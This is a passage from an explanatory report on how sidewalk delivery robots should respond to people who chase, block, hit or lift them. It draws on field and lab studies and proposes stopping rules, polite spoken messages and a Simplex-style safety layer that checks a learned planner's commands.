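In the real shopping complex, the escape method reduced the number of abuse cases. But Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to break off its task each time it escaped. Brščić and Kanda helped design the method, so they are criticizing their own work. Their summary doesn't give the size of the reduction, which a delivery company would need to know before deciding whether it was worth the lost time.

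Leaving early matters because the robot is slow. If the nearest adult is 15 metres away, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs ten seconds to get there. A child jogging at 3 m/s could get there and back in that time. Abuse is also very difficult to stop once several children have joined in, according to earlier research that Nishiwaki and colleagues cite.

Jason Choi, who worked on a children's robot at the South Korean company Naver Labs, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* that robots that try to escape abuse excite children's curiosity and encourage them to continue. He and the Osaka researchers could both be right. A robot that leaves before anyone has touched it may just look like it is going somewhere, whereas one that speeds off after a kick has given the child a reaction.

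The Osaka method has limited relevance to a street. The researchers tested it at one site, on children, with a humanoid robot that had arms and a head. The height rule also misclassifies people. Most wheelchair users sit below 1.4 metres, so the robot would treat them as children and might avoid them. The average 11-year-old is slightly taller than 1.4 metres, so the rule would have classified many of the middle-school-aged children who surrounded a robot in Philadelphia as adults, and the robot might have gone to them for protection.

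A robot is not always safe near adults either. In Los Angeles, a crowd pounded a robot. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes a man who followed a robotic rubbish bin, swore at it, pointed it out to passers-by and asked who was responsible for it. When a passer-by said, "I love them," he walked over and pulled the robot to the ground. The remark may not have caused the attack, but having someone nearby who liked the robot didn't prevent it.

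A chased robot that drives up to bystanders leads an angry person to them. It would be better for the robot to stop where people can see it, such as outside an open shop, and stay a few metres away from everyone.

### Backing away

If someone walks at the robot from the front, it may be able to back away. Two research robots have done this in demonstrations, although neither team was studying abuse.

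*SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) calculates the robot's path and people's reactions to it together. Its model assumes that each person has a preferred velocity, which would take them straight to their goal. The person then chooses the velocity closest to it that avoids a collision over the next couple of seconds. The robot plans two seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

In one staged scene, two people walked at the robot without trying to avoid it. The software predicted that they would go round the robot, so it planned to reverse briefly and then drive forward. They kept coming, and each new plan again began with reversing, so the robot backed away for about eight seconds. When the people stopped, it drove round one of them and continued to its goal.

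The robot retreated for eight seconds without planning the whole retreat in advance. It made a long series of wrong predictions and corrected each one a tenth of a second later. Samavi and colleagues argue that these corrections are enough, because the robot only has to avoid a collision for one step of its plan before it can plan again. Each step lasts a quarter of a second, in which somebody running at 4 m/s covers a metre. The argument also requires free space behind the robot. The scene took place in a laboratory where a motion-capture system tracked the people's heads, and both people walked. It doesn't show how the robot would respond to somebody running at it, or what it would do if a wall blocked its retreat.

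In *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to choose one of 81 nearby points as the robot's next short-term goal. A second program then calculates a path to that point that avoids obstacles and stays within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. They tested the robot in an obstacle-filled corridor with three pedestrians, who were told to avoid giving way to it where possible. In one run, the robot backed away from a pedestrian who deliberately walked towards it, then reached its goal.

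That run was one of the successes. The robot collided with something or someone in 16% of runs, compared with 28% and 59% for two earlier methods, and 0.5% for the same method in simulation. The paper gives 20 runs per method, which cannot produce exactly 16%, so these figures are approximate. Sensors outside the robot tracked the pedestrians. Liu and colleagues say the second program doesn't allow for uncertainty about people's movements, so the robot may pass extremely close to people and hit them if the tracking is poor.

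A robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) did better on an easier task, since people who cross a robot's path are soon gone, unlike people who follow it. One or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path in each of ten trials, and it avoided them all. Its safety score fell slightly below zero as they passed, which should have meant that a collision was possible. But the researchers had trained the software as if the robot and the people were each 5 cm larger in radius than they were, which left some room for error. Ten trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about one in four.

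The people in all these trials were following instructions, so although the trials show that a robot can get out of somebody's way, they can't show whether a hostile person would then lose interest.

A Starship robot injured a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University when it reversed and knocked her down. She had waited for the robot to pass before crossing behind it, according to the campus police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023). The robot had backed up earlier when a car tried to enter the garage, but Van Buhler saw nothing in front of it when it hit her. The attendant is now suing Starship. Her lawsuit alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026).

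Nobody was chasing that robot, but a chase makes the same accident more likely because the software prioritizes the person in front while others gather behind. A robot should reverse only if its rear sensors show a clear path, and only very slowly. At 0.3 m/s, the robot from the earlier stopping-distance examples can stop within about 8 cm.

The robot also needs a limit on how far it will retreat. If it always backs away from an approaching person, anyone can herd it into the road. A limit of two or three metres gives the person some room without letting them steer the robot wherever they like.

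### Comparing the responses

How well each response works depends on who is chasing the robot. The entries for children are based partly on the Osaka study, and the other entries are judgements.

| Who is chasing | Stop | Retreat slowly | Move towards bystanders | Continue slowly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry adult | The robot may take a kick, but it won't run anyone over | Gives the person room if they are in front | Somebody may calm the person down, or get hurt | Reasonable while the person only follows and shouts |
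| Playing children | Leaves them little to play with | Likely to become a game | Can work if a calm adult is close and nobody has hit the robot yet | Gives them something to block |
| Thief | Gives the thief time to force the lid | Gains a few seconds at most | Witnesses may put the thief off | Makes the lid harder to force, but could drag the thief along |
| Person giving a warning | Usually right | Right if the danger is ahead and the way back is clear | Could take the robot into the danger | Usually wrong |

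The robot usually can't tell which of the four is chasing it. Ignoring a warning can do far more harm than stopping for an attacker or a thief, so stopping can be justified even if few pursuers are trying to warn it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping for an attacker costs an average of $500 in repairs and lost food, and that ignoring a genuine warning costs an average of $100,000 in injuries and damage. Stopping is then cheaper if more than about 1 in 200 of the people chasing the robot are trying to warn it. The threshold should be even lower, because most attackers would catch the robot a few seconds later if it drove on, so driving on wouldn't save the full $500 on average.

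### How to stop, and when stopping fails

The robot should stop gradually, in a place that leaves other people room. If it takes two seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s, it travels another 1.5 metres while a runner covers eight, so it has to start slowing when a runner behind it is about seven metres away. Most of those runners will be joggers, so the robot should move to the edge of the pavement as it slows, and set off again once they have passed. A false alarm then delays the robot by only a few seconds and doesn't hold up the jogger.

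With children, how long the robot stays still may matter. Shelly, a tortoise robot that groups of children can stroke and play with, pulls its head and limbs into its shell and stops responding if a child hits, kicks or lifts it. Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018) found that this reduced abuse if it lasted a suitable time. According to IEEE Spectrum, hiding for 14 seconds reduced abuse, but hiding for seven increased it because the children enjoyed making the robot hide. When it hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and left.

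Children got bored and left when Shelly hid for 28 seconds, which is a problem for a toy but a good result for a delivery robot. A robot that stops after a kick should therefore probably stay still for closer to half a minute than a few seconds, if it isn't in anyone's way. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers told the children beforehand that Shelly would hide if they hurt it. Other children also complained when one child's hitting ended the game. A delivery robot is less fun to play with, and nobody is likely to object when someone kicks it.

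Stopping is the wrong response in several situations:

- **The robot is somewhere dangerous.** On a road crossing or a railway line, it has to get clear before it stops.
- **The danger is coming to the robot.** Someone may be shouting because a van is reversing out of a driveway towards it. Stopping there would be a mistake, and the robot should carry on out of the van's way if the path ahead is clear. Choosing stopping places away from driveways makes this less likely.
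- **The runner is escaping from somebody else.** A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement could trap the person. This is another reason to stop at the edge.
- **The person only follows.** If the robot stopped for anyone who walked behind it, a curious teenager could hold it up all evening. It can continue at an ordinary speed while the follower keeps their distance, and let its operator know.

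Stopping also won't end a determined attack. Three men who want to slam a robot on the pavement, as in Sacramento, can lift a stationary one more easily. But the robot couldn't have outrun them, and once they surround it, it can't leave without driving into one of them. The operator can call the police, and the company can pay for the repairs.

### When someone hits, lifts or tips the robot

If somebody hits the robot while it is moving, it should stop. If it is already standing still, it should stay there, because whoever hit it is probably within arm's reach.

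In *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm they built that can respond more forcefully. Its software keeps a "dislike" score. Every tenth of a second, it multiplies the score by a number such as 0.7 and adds an amount that is larger the closer the person is. When the score passes a limit, the arm withdraws, pushes the person away or makes a striking movement, depending on the personality its designers have chosen. The researchers have not yet evaluated the prototype with users, and they warn against strikes that hurt.

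A delivery robot shouldn't copy the arm's movements, but the score could help decide when to alert the operator. The effect of a single accidental bump would fade, while repeated kicks would add up. For kicks to add up, the score would have to fade over minutes, because at the arm's rate a bump loses more than 90% of its effect in 0.7 seconds.

A robot can hold its wheels still with its motors or cut the power to them. Cutting the power is more reliable because a software fault can't then turn the wheels, but the robot may roll away on a slope. American accessibility rules generally allow ramps as steep as 1 in 12. Ignoring friction, a robot that rolled two metres down such a ramp would reach 1.8 m/s, possibly heading into the road. The robot therefore needs brakes that springs hold shut and electricity holds open, so that they grip whenever the power goes off.

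Locked brakes can cause harm too. If the robot has stopped on someone's foot or caught a dog's lead in its wheel, people nearby need to be able to roll it away. They could do so if the robot had a brake-release handle that anyone can find, or if an operator could release the brakes remotely. On a slope, someone has to hold the robot before the brakes are released.

When someone lifts the robot, it should cut power to the wheels at once, because spinning wheels can catch fingers, hair or clothing. It can detect lifting from its motion sensors and from wheels that suddenly turn with almost no resistance. It shouldn't wait to find out whether the person is stealing it or helping it over a kerb, since the wheels could injure either. The lights, cameras and radio should stay on so the operator can see what is happening and speak to the person.

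A robot that falls over can hurt people, as Nishiwaki and colleagues note. A wheeled robot that starts to tip should keep its wheels still and fall. Driving in the direction of the fall could sometimes keep it upright, much as a step steadies a person who has been shoved, but there may be a child on that side. Designers can make falls rarer by putting the battery low and the wheels far apart. Once the robot is on its side, it should cut the power to its wheels.

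The most dangerous moment may come when someone sets a fallen robot back on its wheels. The two people who kicked over a robot in Philadelphia in March did this afterwards, and William Gude does it for fallen robots in Hollywood. The person is leaning over the robot with both hands on it, so if it still has its old command to drive at 1.5 m/s, it could drive into their legs.

A common type of motor controller makes this worse. It adds up the difference between the commanded speed and the measured speed over time, and increases motor power as the total grows. If something jams a wheel for ten seconds, the total can become very large, and the robot may lurch forward when the wheel comes free. The software should erase both the old command and the total whenever the robot stops for an impact, a lift or a fall.

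The power should stay off until the robot is level, all its wheels carry weight and its motion sensors show that nobody is moving it. The robot should then check itself for damage and wait for its operator to confirm that everyone has stepped back. Its first movement should be slow and away from the nearest person.

Cutting the power to a legged robot can make it fall. If someone is carrying it, its legs may swing and its weight may shift suddenly. But keeping the legs stiff can trap the person's fingers, and a robot that keeps trying to walk in the air can kick them in the face.

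It is better for the motors to stop the walking motion and gently resist movement, a little like a door closer. The legs then fold slowly under a load, and the person can move them by hand. The robot should cut the power only when its body is on the ground. It needs more room to restart than a wheeled robot does, because its legs sweep outwards as it stands up and it may fall again if one of them is damaged. The operator should keep it down until everyone is far enough away that neither its legs nor a fall could hit them.

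## What should the robot say or signal?

If a robot stops whenever someone blocks or chases it, the people in front of it often won't know why. It could explain in a few words, but the wrong message could make things worse, for instance by accusing someone of vandalism while they are freeing their dog's lead from its wheel.

### Explaining a stop

Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) collected 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots and 2,067 comments for *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*. They thought the robot's failure to communicate could confuse people or spoil the encounter in 89 of the videos.

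One person filmed a robot that had stopped on an empty pavement and wrongly concluded, "It sees me, so it stopped." At a junction, three out of five drivers stopped completely for a robot that showed no sign of crossing. Another driver reversed to make room for a robot that was only waiting. Another person screamed "stop!" at an approaching robot because nothing showed that it would stop.

The researchers found the videos by searching for delivery robots together with the words "lost" and "why", so confused people are bound to be common in them. The videos can't show how often people misunderstand the robots, but they do show that people get confused because a robot looks the same whether it is waiting for a person, waiting for traffic or stuck. The families at the airport had the same problem when a cleaning robot stopped in front of them.

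A light could distinguish the three cases, but only for people who had learned what its colours meant, and no colours have an agreed meaning on delivery robots yet. A screen that reads "Waiting for you to pass", "Waiting to cross" or "Stuck" is clearer. The robot should describe only its own situation. If it told people to go ahead at a crossing, somebody might step out in front of a car the robot hadn't detected.

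### Asking someone to move

If the person is standing still, the robot may have to ask them to move. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) compares fifteen ways of doing this, drawn from research on human negotiation and persuasion, in two online experiments. One was set in a train station (61 participants) and the other in the participant's own kitchen (93).

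In the station experiment, participants imagined that they were hurrying to put luggage into a locker and that a cleaner needed to get past. They watched short videos of an industrial cleaning robot, a small robot vacuum cleaner, a humanoid robot and a human cleaner. The fifteen strategies ranged from explaining the task to making threats, and the baseline was to wait in silence. Each participant read about five of the strategies and said whether they would move at once, move, finish their task first or refuse. They also rated how acceptable, polite, trustworthy and frightening the behaviour was.

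Polite requests worked best. When the cleaner apologised or thanked people, about 86% said they would move without finishing their task first. When it drew unfavourable attention to the person in front of others, only 41% said they would, and 11% refused outright. Threats and deliberate annoyance worked about as badly, and a command worked no better than silence. These negative strategies also made people trust the cleaner less and fear it more. Explanations and polite requests were as acceptable as silent waiting, and no strategy was more acceptable.

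In the kitchen study, about a third of participants refused to move for a command or a threat, and nine said they would switch the robot off if it used a negative strategy. Pedestrians can kick a delivery robot, though they usually can't switch it off.

At the station, whether people would move did not correlate with whether they found the request acceptable. Babel, Kraus and Baumann suggest that people in public may comply because they feel watched and in a weaker position. A company that only counted how often people stepped aside could therefore annoy many people without noticing.

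The percentages don't predict how people would react on a real street, because the participants were imagining the situation and only about twenty people rated each strategy at the station. But politeness beat commands and threats in both experiments, which makes that result more believable than any single figure. The advice on humour is less convincing. Babel, Kraus and Baumann recommend it for public places, but they also write in their summary of the station results that it was neither effective nor accepted, so a developer should leave it out.

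They also recommend that the robot check whether the person can move before asking them to. This matters most for somebody in a wheelchair on a narrow pavement, who may have nowhere to go. If the person can't move, the robot should say it will back up instead.

A delivery robot may meet the same people every day, and a request that works once could become irritating by the tenth time. In *It Will Not Take Long!* (2022), Babel and other colleagues tested repeated requests in an online experiment where 103 participants dealt with a household robot six times over two sessions. The robot appealed politely, gave a command or stressed how little it was asking for. It also thanked half the participants when they complied.

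Playing down the request and then saying thank you worked best, and people's trust in the robot grew over time. It was also the only approach where participants said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. A stranger on a pavement has less reason to cooperate than someone in their own kitchen, but "It will only take a few seconds" is an easy sentence to add, provided that it is true.

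In the kitchen experiment, one wording of thanks struck people as domineering and persuaded only 26% to move. Thanks in advance can sound like an order, so the robot should thank people only after they have moved.

### Getting the person's attention

A polite request does nothing if the person doesn't notice it. In *Out of my way!*, Friedman, Goedicke and colleagues sent a slim, 1.4-metre-tall robot through a series of office parties. It seemed to be following a white line on the floor by itself, but a hidden researcher was driving it. When a guest stood on the line, the robot stopped and tried to get their attention.

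One robot had a fan that blew air at people up to 1.8 metres away, a screen that showed "Can you move off the line so I can get through?", and a loudspeaker that played a high-pitched, wordless version of "excuse me".

| What the robot used | Encounters | Guest moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air | 11 | 18% |
| Air and text | 64 | 27% |
| Air, text and sound | 21 | 57% |

The trend makes sense, since a guest facing away can't read a screen. But the 57% comes from only four guests, and some of them were blocking the robot and then moving for fun. The researchers never tested sound alone, or sound with text but no air, so it isn't clear how much the fan contributed. It would probably contribute nothing on a windy street. A delivery robot should use sound and text together, which also makes the request accessible to people who can't hear or can't see.

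Some guests noticed the robot without understanding what it wanted. A sound that attracts attention therefore has to come with words that explain why.

Paying people to move, for example with a discount code, would reward them for standing in the way, and it might not work. In *Too good to be true*, a person or a robot offered people either a cookie or a cookie and $2. People were less likely to accept when the offer included money, even when it came from a robot, because they suspected a hidden catch. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody in the experiment was blocking anything, but it is another reason to explain a request instead of offering a reward.

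### Asking passers-by for help

Sometimes the person in the way could help the robot, like the students in Los Angeles who were clearing scooters. In the TikTok videos, 14 robots were stuck and passers-by helped 13 of them. They pushed robots, moved obstacles and pressed crossing buttons. Six people stepped in front of a robot to test it, but nobody interfered with a robot that was already in difficulty.

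Posted videos of stuck robots make the public look extremely helpful, but many of the helpers were the people filming, and people who walk past a stuck robot don't usually post a video of it.

For a field study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a robot from a white box on wheels with an "on delivery" sign and drove it by remote control round a university campus in Sydney. They made it appear unsure whether it could cross a leafy puddle. Two flaps opened to reveal a pair of lenses, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. The researchers wanted people to help out of curiosity rather than obligation.

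In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people walked past, so there was roughly one episode of help for every 450 passers-by. Most people didn't notice the robot. The researchers added a waving flag and later a two-note beep. The beep made more people look but had little effect on how often they helped. At the busiest site, people helped four times in two and a half hours with the flag alone, and six times in three hours with the flag and the beep.

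The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help. Three thought the beep was a warning not to bump into it. Another nine understood that it was in trouble but still left, mostly because it was somebody else's property or because they didn't feel qualified to help.

A spoken request would probably have solved the first problem. The researchers avoided speech because participants in their earlier laboratory work had found spoken requests for help impolite, but their own results show that a robot can lose a lot of help by being subtle. A stuck delivery robot could say, "This robot is stuck. Could you move the scooter, please?" People who hear this know what the trouble is and that they have permission to touch things.

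A robot should ask only for small, safe favours. It shouldn't ask anyone to step into a road or lift 150 pounds. Passers-by don't work for the company, so if nobody responds, the robot should leave the problem to its operator.

People seem to respond well when a robot thanks them afterwards. In the TikTok videos, all eight people whom a robot thanked replied, with phrases such as "you're welcome". At least some of them knew they were on camera, which may have made them more gracious.

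### When somebody shouts

None of these requests were addressed to people who were already angry. A robot has to recognise an insult before it can answer it, and speech recognisers make many mistakes with shouting. If the robot mistook a warning about an approaching van for an insult and replied "Please be polite", it would lose time it needed to move out of the way.

When the robot stops because somebody shouted "stop", it should show the word "Stopped". It should not respond to insults, because arguing achieves little and somebody shouting at a robot for fun, or for a camera, wants it to answer. If the shouting continues, the operator can listen and decide whether to speak. An operator who speaks should say that they are a person, because people may want to complain to somebody who can do something about it.

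### When somebody hits the robot

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot can get onlookers to defend it. Each of their 48 participants learned Braille letters alongside an actor posing as another volunteer. When he gave wrong answers, he took out his frustration on Cozmo, a small toy robot on the table, first insulting it, then lifting it, shaking it and knocking it over.

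For a third of the participants, the robot ignored the man's abuse. For another third, it made a sad movement, lowered its head and shut down for 15 seconds. For the rest, it acted sad during the insults and angry once the abuse became physical.

Almost everybody helped the robot in some way. Forty-five participants set it upright, 38 of them in front of the actor, usually within seconds. Twenty-seven made comments that discouraged the abuse, although nobody told the actor outright to stop. People who didn't think they had intervened often said it wasn't their place or they didn't know him.

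The robot's response made no significant difference to how many people intervened, but 45 of the 48 participants set it upright, so there was little room for one response to do better than another. Participants were more distressed when the robot shut down than when it acted sad and angry, averaging 5.7 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Some in the emotional group said the robot was annoying, and none of those in the group who reported intervening said they had felt bad for it. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may have looked able to defend itself.

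The researchers conclude that shutting down seemed to be the best way for the robot to motivate people to help, but their evidence supports only the claim that it upset people more. The experiment also had little in common with a street attack, since the actor posed no threat to the participants and they could pick the robot up with one hand.

Many people who helped the robot felt sorry for it, but others wanted it to work or didn't want anyone to break it. One person who helped in Sydney worried that somebody's delivery would be late. A delivery robot can appeal to these practical concerns by saying what it is doing, without pretending to have feelings.

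The robot shouldn't ask bystanders to defend it. A passer-by can safely shoo off a group of children, as one did in Philadelphia, but somebody who confronts three men smashing a robot could get badly hurt. The robot should instead say that it has alerted its operator, so that onlookers know someone else is dealing with the attack.

In *Reaction to physical assault*, a design guide from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Layer and Pollmann recommend that the robot give its attacker a short, direct message. They offer two versions, a legal warning ("Vandalism can have legal consequences") and an expression of feeling ("I don't like being damaged"). They say that user studies found the two similarly effective, but they don't give figures or a sample size, or say whether either message worked better than silence.

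The legal warning can be wrong because the robot can't determine who is at fault. Li Gordon-Washington kicked a robot that had just hit her, and a lecture about vandalism would have been both mistaken and insulting. A small child wouldn't understand the warning. "Please don't damage this robot" is safer because it makes no claim about the law or the person's motives.

Even that message is wrong if the robot touched the person first. The robot should check its last few seconds of movement and contact data before it plays anything. If it may have caused the contact, it should apologise, say that it has stopped and ask whether the person needs help.

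### How an attack affects onlookers

In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues argue that a robot should object to abuse for the sake of the people watching. They showed each of 417 people, mostly young adults, one of four 11-second videos. In each video, a man pushed a victim against a table, then pretended to suffocate them with a plastic bag and a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot presented as male or female.

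Participants found it distressing to watch the robot being attacked, though less so than watching a person being attacked. They reported more distress when the victim was presented as female. Women and non-binary participants reported more distress than men, and people who had experienced psychological aggression in the past year tended to be more upset. Men who saw the robot attacked found the video somewhat more amusing than men who saw a human victim.

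Every victim in the experiment stayed silent, so the results don't show how people judge a robot that objects, cries or fights back. Garcia Goo and colleagues base their advice on other research, which suggests that a robot that lets people break a social norm without comment can weaken that norm. This is a reason for the robot to object once, in plain words, but not to repeat the objection for as long as the attack lasts.

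The results are also a reason not to make the attack look or sound worse. If a silent video of a robot is distressing, screams from a robot on the pavement would probably upset some passers-by much more, especially those who have been attacked themselves.

### Distress sounds and sirens

A cry or a siren could startle an attacker into stopping, make a thief aware that people are looking, and bring help from people nearby who can't see the robot. Starship's robots already have a loud siren for tampering.

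The evidence that cries help a robot is weak. Cozmo's sad and angry noises did not measurably increase the help it received, and they annoyed some potential helpers. Cries are a particular problem around children, who find a robot that squeals when kicked more entertaining than one that does not react.

None of these experiments tested a siren, so a developer has to reason from what different people want. A siren is most likely to help against theft, because a thief would prefer not to be seen. If a man were filming himself toppling the robot, the siren would make his video better. A frightened person might think the noise meant the robot was about to do something, and hit it harder. If a dog's lead were caught in the wheel, the siren would terrify the dog and make it pull.

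A siren also makes it harder for blind pedestrians to hear traffic and for people to hear any warning bystanders shout, and the operator can't talk to anybody over the noise.

Another difficulty is that a siren is much louder for the person next to the robot than for people farther away. In the open, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the company wants people eight metres away to hear the siren at 80 decibels, about as loud as heavy traffic, somebody one metre away would hear it at about 98 decibels. That person may be a thief, but could also be a child or somebody standing the robot back up.

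If a pursuit detector triggered the siren, most of the alarms would probably be false, and most would be set off by joggers. A sensor on the cargo lid would be a more reliable trigger, but a customer struggling with the phone app might also set it off.

A siren is defensible only if an operator has looked at the scene and seen a theft, and nobody's head is close to the loudspeaker. It should last only a few seconds, because if that doesn't work, a longer siren probably won't either, and the company can replace a stolen meal.

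### Is a cry of pain manipulative?

Even if distress sounds worked, there would be an ethical objection to them, because the company would be using a false impression to get strangers to protect its property. A whimper gives people the impression that the delivery robot is in pain. The company knows it isn't, and chooses the sound because sympathy may make people act before they consider whether a robot can feel pain.

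A defender of the whimper could reply that it deceives nobody. Adults know that a box on wheels has no feelings, just as people who cry at a puppet show know the puppet is made of wood. The defender could add that the purpose is respectable, because the whimper puts pressure on someone who is doing something wrong and is gentler than a siren or an arrest.

This reply is partly right, because an emotional signal isn't automatically a lie. Nobody who hears a recorded "sorry for the delay" at a station thinks the loudspeaker feels regret. But the comparison with a puppet show works only for people who know the display is an act. Many of the children in Osaka thought they were hurting the robot, so a whimper would confirm a false belief. Since they kept hitting the robot despite that belief, the whimper might not even protect it.

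Unlike the audience at a puppet show, people on a street haven't chosen to watch. A robot's whimper reaches everyone within earshot, including people who have done nothing wrong. The attacker may just laugh, while the most sympathetic people are the most likely to step in and could get hurt defending a machine that feels nothing.

The objection doesn't rule out every response that makes people feel sorry for the robot. A robot that stops after a blow does so for safety, so if an onlooker feels sorry for it, the company hasn't misled them. But if the designers add a drooping head and a fading sigh, the objection applies again. (Cozmo's shutdown began with a sad movement, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a plain one.)

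Like the whimper, though to a lesser degree, "I don't like being damaged" implies that the robot has feelings, so it would breach the requirement that every message be true. Layer and Pollmann's results suggest that a company would lose little by leaving it out, since the message that claimed no feelings worked about as well.

### A sample script

The script below is for a delivery robot on a pavement where people have room to move. The robot speaks each line and shows it on a screen. The timings are judgement calls.

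| Situation | What the robot says or does | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops for somebody | Shows "Waiting for you to pass" without speaking | Yu and colleagues' videos show that unexplained stops confuse people; the wording is a judgement |
| The person is still there after 5 seconds | Soft chime, then "Excuse me. This robot is making a delivery. Could you let it past, please?" | Babel, Kraus and Baumann for the explanation and politeness; Friedman and colleagues, weakly, for combining sound and text |
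| 15 seconds later | "It will only take a few seconds." | *It Will Not Take Long!*, which tested a household robot |
| The person moves | "Thank you." | The same experiment, and the replies in the TikTok videos |
| The person stays | Nothing more until it leaves, then "This robot is turning round. Please keep clear." | Judgement |
| Somebody shouts "stop" | Stops and shows "Stopped" | Judgement |
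| Somebody insults it | Nothing | Judgement |
| Somebody hits it | Stops. "Please don't damage this robot. It has alerted its operator." | Layer and Pollmann for a short, direct message; the wording is a judgement |
| It may have hit the person first | Stops. "Sorry. This robot has stopped. Do you need help?" | Judgement |
| The attack continues | Silence for about half a minute, with its lights on and wheels still | The experiment with the tortoise robot Shelly, which involved children and a toy; the operator can speak at any time |

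The robot should speak at about conversational volume, and louder only if the street is noisy. It should play each line once per encounter, because repeating a request is the annoyance strategy that did badly in the imaginary train station scenario. "This robot" sounds stiffer than "I", but it avoids suggesting that the machine has feelings. A company should also test translations with local people. Babel, Kraus and Baumann cite research in which Germans and Chinese people reacted differently to a small delivery robot that made assertive requests.

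Carolyn Marvin would hear two requests in the first 20 seconds. She would learn nothing new from a third, so the robot should stay quiet until it turns round.

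## How can a robot be built to respond safely to what nobody foresaw?

A script covers only the situations its writers thought of, and no developer can write a rule for everything people will do to a robot, such as lifting it into a shopping trolley, tying balloons to it or throwing a coat over it. Software that interprets a situation as it happens will sometimes get it wrong.

The robot's physical safety shouldn't depend on interpreting the situation correctly. If the software mistakes a helper for a thief, the helper should be in no more danger than if it had identified them correctly. Engineers can achieve this by splitting the software into two parts. The first interprets the scene and proposes what to do, and it may be wrong. The second is small enough to check thoroughly, and every command to the wheels must pass through it.

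### One part proposes, the other permits

The planner, which proposes actions, can include a vision-language model or a *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such models can often describe things that nobody programmed them to recognise. Such a model would probably have identified the baby goat that made a Serve robot freeze in Los Angeles, and might have proposed waiting for its owner. But the same model might later propose something absurd, and nobody can check all its possible answers in advance.

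Engineers often use the *Simplex architecture* to guard against an unreliable planner's mistakes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that guarantees safety, and a module that switches between them. In a delivery robot, the planner is the high-performance controller. The other two are in the safety layer, where the simpler controller mostly brakes.

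*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes movements, but the robot makes only those that pass the safety check. The simple controller can be safe without having the planner's abilities, such as delivering a meal.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a safety monitor on a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor ran in an isolated part of the same computer, without internet access, and used only lidar, because cameras measure distance less reliably. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was fairly near and 1 m/s when it was nearer, and stopped the rover when the obstacle was very close. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network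 could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

The monitor measured distance only straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, which was enough for a rover that drove only forwards. A delivery robot also reverses, and people approach it from behind, so its safety layer has to cover every direction.

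### The switching rule

A simple version of the rule for a delivery robot might look like this, with invented times:

```
repeat every 0.1 seconds:
    proposal = the planner's latest command
    problem = none

    if the proposal is more than 0.3 seconds old:
        problem = minor
    if the robot might not stop in time after obeying it:
        problem = minor
    if it breaks the speed or force limit:
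        problem = minor
    if a safety sensor is covered, faulty or sending no data:
        problem = serious
    if someone has hit, lifted, tipped or dragged the robot:
        problem = serious

    if problem is not none:
        mode = fallback
    if problem is serious:
        locked = yes
        call the operator

    if mode is fallback
       and there has been no problem for 2 seconds
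       and (locked is no, or the operator has since confirmed
            that everyone is clear):
        mode = planner
        locked = no

    if mode is planner: send the proposal to the wheels
    otherwise: send the fallback command for this situation
```

The robot uses the passive-safety formula to check that it can stop in time. The force limit cuts the motor power if a wheel meets more resistance than a pavement should cause, for example when it presses against somebody's foot. A language model usually can't respond within 0.3 seconds, so it should only propose a route, and a faster conventional planner should turn that route into wheel commands.

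The robot switches to the fallback immediately but switches back only after two seconds without a problem. Otherwise, somebody standing right at the distance limit could make it start and stop several times a second, which engineers call *chattering*. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) associates chattering with a rival design, the safety filter, which continually adjusts the planner's commands instead of replacing them. Simplex's own drawback is that the planner may act only in conditions from which the fallback can provably recover, so if the developer can prove little about the fallback, the robot will stop often.

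The last line of the rule, the fallback, is the hardest to write because the right response depends on where the robot is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, concludes that no response is safe everywhere. The robot should brake on a pavement but usually not on a crossing, so the safety layer must at least determine correctly whether the robot is in the road.

A safety layer also can't make the robot behave considerately. It would have allowed the two robots in Hollywood to roll up to paramedics treating a man on the pavement, because neither robot was about to hit anyone. The planner has to recognise an emergency scene, and when it fails, the robot will get in the way without breaking any physical limit.

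### A coat over the robot

Suppose a robot is driving along a pavement at 1.5 m/s when somebody throws a coat over it, shouts and starts to drag it backwards. *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Anderson and Shumailov, 2021) mentions similar incidents, in which people covered security robots with tarpaulins or blinded them by putting sauce on their sensors.

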